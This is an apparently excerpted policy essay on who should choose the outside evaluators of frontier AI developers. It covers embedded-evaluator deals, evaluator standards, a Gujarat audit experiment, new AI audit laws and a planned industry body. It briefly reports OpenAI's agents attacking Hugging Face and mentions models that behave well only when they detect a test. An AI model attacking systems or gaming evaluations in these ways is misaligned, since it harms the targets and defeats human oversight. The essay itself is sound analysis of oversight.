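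Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI approves individual researchers in many cases and has the final say on much of what they investigate. Any company would screen strangers before showing them its most valuable secrets, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI rejected someone over security or over their opinions. OpenAI could easily fix this by letting each evaluator publish how many of its people OpenAI had rejected and the general reasons.

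OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. The claim about standards is only half right, because although no law or industry-wide agreement set the terms, the AI Evaluator Forum had published minimum conditions two months before. Anthropic had also given METR much broader access in October, so OpenAI had a rival's example to follow.

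The promise to deepen access is more plausible because Transluce and OpenAI have agreed that they intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027. Transluce wrote that its current access is not comparable to an employee's.

The argument resumed in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was treating the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, answered that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Chen said the assessors have access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, its transcripts and monitors, and staff, and that Apollo can ask for more. He was also disappointed that somebody would try to influence decisions in public while talks continued.

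Neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, Infobae reports, so it is hard to say who is right. Nightingale's researchers predict that Apollo will probably have to report that it reached no conclusion. That would frustrate everyone, but it would be more honest than a clean report based on a small part of the evidence.

The quarrel is reassuring in one way, because Apollo criticised the company that chose it while the work was still going on, and a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do that. But Chen's irritation is a reminder that OpenAI can decide not to invite Apollo back.

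### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September. They set out five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent. No frontier AI company should own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make any payment or other reward depend on their findings. They should have full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest.
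2. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them explain where their conclusions differ.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to talk freely to the company's board. The company should have only a limited time to redact their reports, and only to protect a few interests such as security and intellectual property.
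4. Companies should not be able to retaliate against evaluators through lawsuits or by cutting off their funding.
5. Evaluators should have the access of highly privileged employees, except to data belonging to customers and other third parties, and should be able to speak candidly with staff one to one.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, signed the letter in a personal capacity, as did staff of Transluce, SecureBio and METR. People who work for evaluators have an interest in evaluators getting better access and secure funding. That doesn't make the conditions wrong, but people at risk from AI might have put the power to stop a release first on their list.

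The second condition applies to each company as a whole. Both have engaged several organisations, but neither appears to have published a right for evaluators to compare conclusions, so both partly meet it. The table's marks for the other four conditions are based on the public terms. The marks involve judgement, especially where those terms give little detail.

| Arrangement | Independence | Openness | Protection from retaliation | Employee-level access |
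|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | Not met | Not met | Open | Not met |
| Anthropic and Accenture | Not met | Open | Open | Not met |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Open | Partly met | Open | Not met |
| OpenAI and METR | Met | Partly met | Partly met | Not met |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Met | Partly met | Partly met | Not met |
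| OpenAI and Goodfire | Open | Open | Open | Open |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to meeting the standard for outside evaluators, but it falls short on access and openness. The standard lets a developer withhold other people's data, but Anthropic also withholds its architecture and legal material. No public term lets METR contact Anthropic's board directly. Transluce can contact OpenAI's safety committee directly, but it can't publish results on internal-only models. METR and Transluce have some protection from retaliation because they don't depend on the developer's money, though they have no publicly known protection from lawsuits.

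Neither SecureBio nor Accenture meets the standard for independence in the Forum's letter. SecureBio lacks editorial control, and Accenture has other business with Anthropic. The letter doesn't forbid developers to pay evaluators, so Accenture's fees alone would not disqualify it.

Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the letter, and eight weeks later his organisation announced terms that do not meet the letter's fifth condition. Transluce was candid about this and probably thought that limited access was better than none. But a developer has little reason to offer the letter's minimum conditions if the signatories will accept less.

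The signatories ask developers to rely on independent evaluators but don't ask that someone other than the developer choose them, so a company could satisfy all five conditions with evaluators it picked itself.

### Who investigated the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI had already let outside investigators in once that summer, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. They were two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. OpenAI controlled how long they could spend on site. Mother Jones reports that they began with two days and that OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. METR says in *Featured Research* that it takes no compensation for its work with developers, though companies including OpenAI have given it access and computing credits.

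The investigators published their report on 26 August. They acknowledged that they had too much material to analyse without delegating much of the work to AI agents, whose judgement was significantly worse than human researchers'. Greenblatt added that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

Mother Jones concluded that the report was "not exactly a complete study". That is a fair criticism of its time and method, not of the investigators' loyalties. OpenAI's choice of investigators seems to have damaged the report's credibility much less than one might expect. Jacob Coxon found the report alarming and soon afterwards resigned from Anthropic. OpenAI cited the independent reports in its defence when California sued it. Both a worried researcher and the company treated the report as reliable, which is fairly good evidence that it was accepted, though two readers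 are a very small sample.

The report establishes that some bad things happened, but the six-day visit behind it was too short to rule out worse ones.

### Whether the choice taints the result

An outsider might reject every report by an evaluator whom the developer chose. The developer knows the candidates' methods and reputations, so it can pick a lenient one even if all of them are honest. The evaluator also knows that the developer will decide whether to invite it back, which may discourage criticism.

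One reply is that few other organisations could do the work, which involves reading a model's training records and recognising a model that behaves well only because it has detected a test. This shortage limits a developer's ability to shop around for an evaluator, and both Anthropic and OpenAI ended up with METR. But it also concentrates the work in the small network that Paul Christiano's career illustrates. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR answers that it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives, which addresses the concern about money better than the one about friendships.

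Refusing payment makes an evaluator less dependent on a developer, because an evaluator with its own funds can keep operating if the developer dislikes its findings. But an organisation that studies the most advanced models still needs access to them, which only a few companies can provide. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, yet it will write its first report while hoping for the broader access that OpenAI has discussed for 2027. A developer could weaken the incentive to please it by committing to the second assessment, on fixed terms, before the first report appears.

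The best reply to doubts about evaluators chosen by developers is that they have published findings unfavourable to those developers. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on automated AI research and wrote that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had used a staff survey as evidence, but METR found that little could be learned from it about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator, so in this case an unfavourable review evidently did not lead the developer to drop the evaluator.

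These examples suggest that the objection is too broad if it applies to every report, though they don't show what other evaluators left out or which evaluators the developers never invited. In the earlier calculation on captured reviewers, suspicion of capture made a clearance less convincing but not a refusal. Similarly, METR's criticism of Anthropic is believable no matter who picked METR. A clean report on OpenAI's largest training run would deserve more doubt because OpenAI chose both the evaluator and the run.

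A developer could reduce that doubt without giving up the choice altogether. Since 2002, American law has required the audit committee of a listed company's board, whose members must be independent of management, to hire, pay and oversee the auditor. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could choose evaluators in the same way, approve their staff, and be the only body able to end a contract early. It already receives Transluce's unredacted findings, so it would need little new confidential information. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could take this role, since its trustees own no shares in the company. But the committee's members and the trustees are chosen by bodies inside the developer's structure, so an outsider who distrusts those bodies would have little reason to trust their choice of evaluator.

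## Reviewers assigned by the state, an industry body or lot

Someone who distrusts a developer's own board might still trust a reviewer assigned by an outsider. The best evidence that assignment changes what reviewers report comes from a two-year experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

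### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required the plants most likely to pollute to submit a yearly audit. The plant usually hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons and measure the pollution from its chimneys and drains. Auditors needed technical degrees and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certificate for a false report.

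Plants shopped around anyway. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new system with four parts:

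- A random draw decided which auditor each plant had to use.
- A central pool of money, which the researchers had raised, paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges measured again, unannounced, at a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees depending on how well their readings matched the re-checks.

The researchers also had the colleges re-check some plants that still hired their own auditors. Those auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the re-checks found that only 41% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

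Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants that had not hired them, so better auditors don't explain the change. This is the most important result for AI developers, since it suggests that the same evaluator may report differently depending on who gave it the job.

Average pollution at the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network to which Duflo and colleagues belong. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Honest reports evidently changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them. It seldom threatened to close plants that were slightly over the limit, but it closed, cut off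 or threatened most of those at more than ten times the limit.

The experiment can't show how much random assignment achieved by itself, because every treated plant got all the reforms. Duflo and colleagues think the reforms depended on one another. Randomly assigned auditors might still have skipped measurements if they were poorly paid, and auditors whose work was re-checked would still have gained business by being lenient if plants could dismiss them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not introduce it at random.

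The researchers also measured whether auditors told the truth, not whether anyone accepted the audits. The closest evidence on acceptance is how the regulator responded. Before the experiment, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, and the regulator barely read them. Afterwards, the regulator adopted much of the new system. 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, reports that the regulator's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors so that neither they nor the officials can influence who audits whom. The regulator apparently found the new audits worth having, but nobody seems to have asked the people living near the plants what they thought of them.

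An AI developer is much harder to audit than a chimney. A college could measure the same chimney again within a couple of weeks, but if a second team also found no sign of deception in a model, both teams might have missed it. Duflo and colleagues also suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where auditors need a long time to learn a client's business.

### Who would choose the reviewer

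Gujarat's old system let plants choose from a list of certified auditors. Most current proposals for AI would let developers choose their auditors, either from a similar list or without one.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) is the first American law requiring large AI developers to have an independent audit every year. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the act as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. However, each developer still chooses and hires its own auditor.

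The auditor's job is also fairly narrow. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the reviews compliance audits, which check whether a developer has followed the rules. The rules require developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers internal governance and the risks of models used only inside the company, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). An audit could help outsiders see whether a developer follows its own procedures, which Buchanan and Keohane would call a test of its integrity. It would not necessarily show whether a particular model was safe enough to release.

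Two Californian bills from 2025 would regulate the reviewers. AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and take complaints of misconduct. SB 813 would let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers. Certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits. Neither bill seems to have been in force by July 2026, when Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* compared the Illinois act with New York's RAISE Act and SB 53, California's existing law on safety frameworks.

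Under either bill, a developer could still choose from the approved names. Gujarat's auditors also had to register and could lose their certificates, yet false reports were common. Registration can keep out unqualified auditors, but it does little to reduce the incentive for qualified ones to please clients who might hire them again.

However, there is a case for letting developers choose. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a system much like SB 813, in which government authorises several private bodies and a developer may opt in to oversight by one of them in return for protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, and that competing bodies could try different methods. He includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but they would have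 to work better than Gujarat's did, because a certifier that developers can leave has a similar reason to be lenient.

Six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that it fits on one page. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers as internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to review the audits and make sure problems are fixed. President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcement.

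After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies also aim to have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027. Each company will choose its own auditor, and its board will decide what to do about the findings.

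Officials from the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created in October to coordinate federal AI policy, held that meeting. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the force. He is the closest thing the Accord has to an overseer, but no reported term lets him approve or reject an auditor. One of his vice chairs, Andrew Ferguson, has more power over the companies because he also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating several AI companies under existing consumer law.

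Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body of their own. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful models before release. OpenAI confirmed in September that the three companies were working on the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

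The companies had first wanted federal oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that by late September they intended to go ahead without it and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reported that they had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to be its chief executive. They had also contacted Arati Prabhakar, a former director of the White House science office, about leading it. The body appears not to have launched by early December.

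The companies had not decided whether the body would test models itself. If it did, developers could no longer pick their own reviewers, although three developers would have set up the reviewing organisation. If it only wrote benchmarks, developers could keep choosing their own evaluators.

| Scheme | Who picks the reviewer? | Does the developer still choose? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
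| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Yes | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | The developer, from enrolled auditors | Yes, from a list | A 2025 bill, apparently not in force |
| California SB 813 | The developer, from approved certifiers | Yes, from a list | A 2025 bill, apparently not in force |
| White House Accord | Each company that signed | Yes | Companies due to hire auditors by 31 December |
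| Planned standards body | Undecided | Not if the body tests models itself | No launch apparent |
| Gujarat's pollution audits | Software, by lot | No | Adopted in 2015 |

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes two other ideas under discussion that autumn. The FRONTIER Act, a House of Representatives proposal that OpenAI supports, would require developers to embed outside evaluators. Elon Musk wanted rival companies, including Chinese ones, to test each other's models before release. Rivals would have the expertise and little reason to be lenient, but they might exaggerate a problem to delay a competitor or agree to go easy on each other.

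### The comparison with FINRA

Hassabis took his model from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes FINRA as an industry-funded body supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets.

A brokerage doesn't choose its FINRA examiner, because FINRA sends its own staff. It can't easily avoid FINRA either, since federal law requires nearly every firm that trades for the public to join. Member firms elect some of FINRA's governors, but governors from outside the industry outnumber those from inside. The SEC has to approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. The president nominates the SEC's members and the Senate confirms them, so a FINRA examiner's authority can be traced partly to elected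 officials.

Examiners from the planned AI body would get their authority from three companies. The body would have no legal power to make anyone join, and Mark Zuckerberg has already rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. Even FINRA's power over its members depends on the government. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

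The AI companies could give their body some power by contract, for instance by promising not to release a model that failed its tests. But an agreement among competitors to hold back products could violate competition law. Ball warns that even sharing safety information directly could raise antitrust problems, and suggests sharing it through a third party. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, a smaller AI company, has accused the leading laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. His company competes with them, but his question about who gets to write the rules is fair.

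FINRA's record is mixed. Bernard Madoff did not choose his examiners, yet FINRA and its predecessor examined his brokerage for years without exposing his fraud. Madoff had once chaired the Nasdaq stock market, which the predecessor ran. FINRA could answer that the fraud was in his advisory business, outside its remit. The SEC did have authority over that business, but it also missed the fraud despite repeated warnings.

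### Should someone else make the choice?

Written out in full, the case for assigning reviewers to AI developers goes like this:

1. A reviewer who wants more work from a developer has a reason to go easy on it.
2. That reason goes away if somebody else assigns the reviewer and the developer can't refuse.
3. Enough people can do the work for the assigned reviewer to be competent.
4. Whoever makes the assignment has less reason than the developer to want a false result.
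5. People should therefore be readier to accept an assigned reviewer's findings.

The evidence from Gujarat supports the first premise well, but reviewers who have a reason to be lenient are not always lenient. METR takes no payment from developers and has publicly criticised Anthropic's work. Duflo and colleagues also suggest that a good reputation may be worth more to each auditor in a market with few auditors, though they add that American experience shows reputation is not enough without oversight.

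The second premise leaves out other ways a developer could influence a reviewer, such as the prospect of a job or limits on access. In Gujarat the auditor could measure the pollution directly, but an assigned AI evaluator would still depend on the developer for access. Assignment would need to come with a right to access and a ban on working for the developer for some time afterwards.

Secrecy is a serious difficulty when developers don't choose their reviewers. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture even from evaluators it chose, and a developer would be more wary of a reviewer assigned to it. It would be reasonable to let a developer object to a reviewer with a real conflict of interest, provided that somebody else ruled on the objection, because an unrestricted veto would give most of the choice back to the developer.

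The shortage of qualified people is the main problem with the third premise. Between 34 and 42 audit firms took part each year in Gujarat, but perhaps only a handful of organisations can study the most advanced AI models. An invented example shows why the number matters. Suppose that five organisations could review a model, and that they would find a serious hidden problem, if there was one, 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of the time. One model in five has such a problem, and none of the organisations raises false alarms.

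| How the reviewer gets the job | Average share of problems found | Clean reports that hide a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Developer picks the weakest | 50% | 11.1% |
| Draw between the two weakest, because the others are busy | 55% | 10.1% |
| Draw after the developer has struck out the two best | 60% | 9.1% |
| Draw among all five | 70% | 7.0% |
| Developer picks the best | 90% | 2.4% |

Drawing the reviewer by lot protects people from a developer that wants an easy review, but it gives worse results than letting a developer choose when that developer wants a hard one. If both kinds of developer are equally likely, an outsider would expect 7.0% of clean reports to miss a problem under either method. On these figures, assignment is worth having only if developers are more likely to want an easy review than a hard one. The figures also assume that each organisation works equally hard however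 it got the job, and the evidence from Gujarat suggests that it might not. If the same evaluator becomes stricter once its next contract no longer depends on the developer, assignment is worth more than the table implies.

The fourth premise depends on who assigns the reviewers. A government can pick reviewers for their politics, or replace them after an election. Clayton serves a president who has dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes" and wants America to stay ahead, so a reviewer his force picked might feel pressure to clear American models. A later administration might push the other way. ETV Bharat reports that industry insiders also doubt that the federal centre that already tests models has the expertise or money to do it properly.

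An industry body would probably attract experts more easily, but the companies it tests would pay for it. Its founders might agree on tests that all their models could pass, or on tests so expensive that smaller rivals could not afford them. Ferguson has warned about companies using safety to build a "moat" against competition. At FINRA, outside governors and SEC supervision limit this danger, but the planned body so far has no known equivalent of either.

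Even accurate findings may not change what a company does. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change how companies behave without other measures, including a duty to fix what the testers find. Gujarat's regulator, by contrast, could close a plant. Of the schemes here, only the Illinois act is backed by a state, and its audits check compliance.

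### Who would accept an assigned reviewer

No study appears to have compared how willing people are to accept reviewers of AI developers when a government, an industry body or a lottery assigns them. This section therefore relies mainly on argument, with some support from polls and statements by the people involved.

A government reviewer might satisfy Americans who trust the companies least, but in Pew's 2024 survey, about as many people lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI as lacked confidence in the companies. People who fear that AI could kill everyone would have a particular reason to doubt a clearance from an administration that calls such fears hoaxes, but much less reason to doubt a refusal. Outside the United States, a reviewer who answered to the head of American intelligence could alarm people who had no objection to the developer.

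The developers' own staff might accept the planned industry body more readily, since they could recognise its examiners as competent colleagues. Zuckerberg and Gomez seem unlikely to accept it, because they object to leading companies setting standards for the rest. People who want AI development to slow down may also suspect it of being lenient towards its founders.

Even when a lottery selects the reviewer, somebody has to decide which organisations are eligible. An administration or company that controlled the list would control much of the result.

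FINRA has a partial answer to this in its arbitration between brokers and their customers. A computer draws a list of possible arbitrators at random, and each side strikes out some names and ranks the rest. An AI version could let the developer strike one organisation and a public official strike another before the draw. In the example, the developer would presumably remove the organisation that finds 90% of problems, and the official would remove the one that finds 50%. The remaining three would still find 70% on average, and each side could remove the reviewer it trusted least. With only three qualified organisations, though, the two strikes would leave only one, so the selection would no longer be random.
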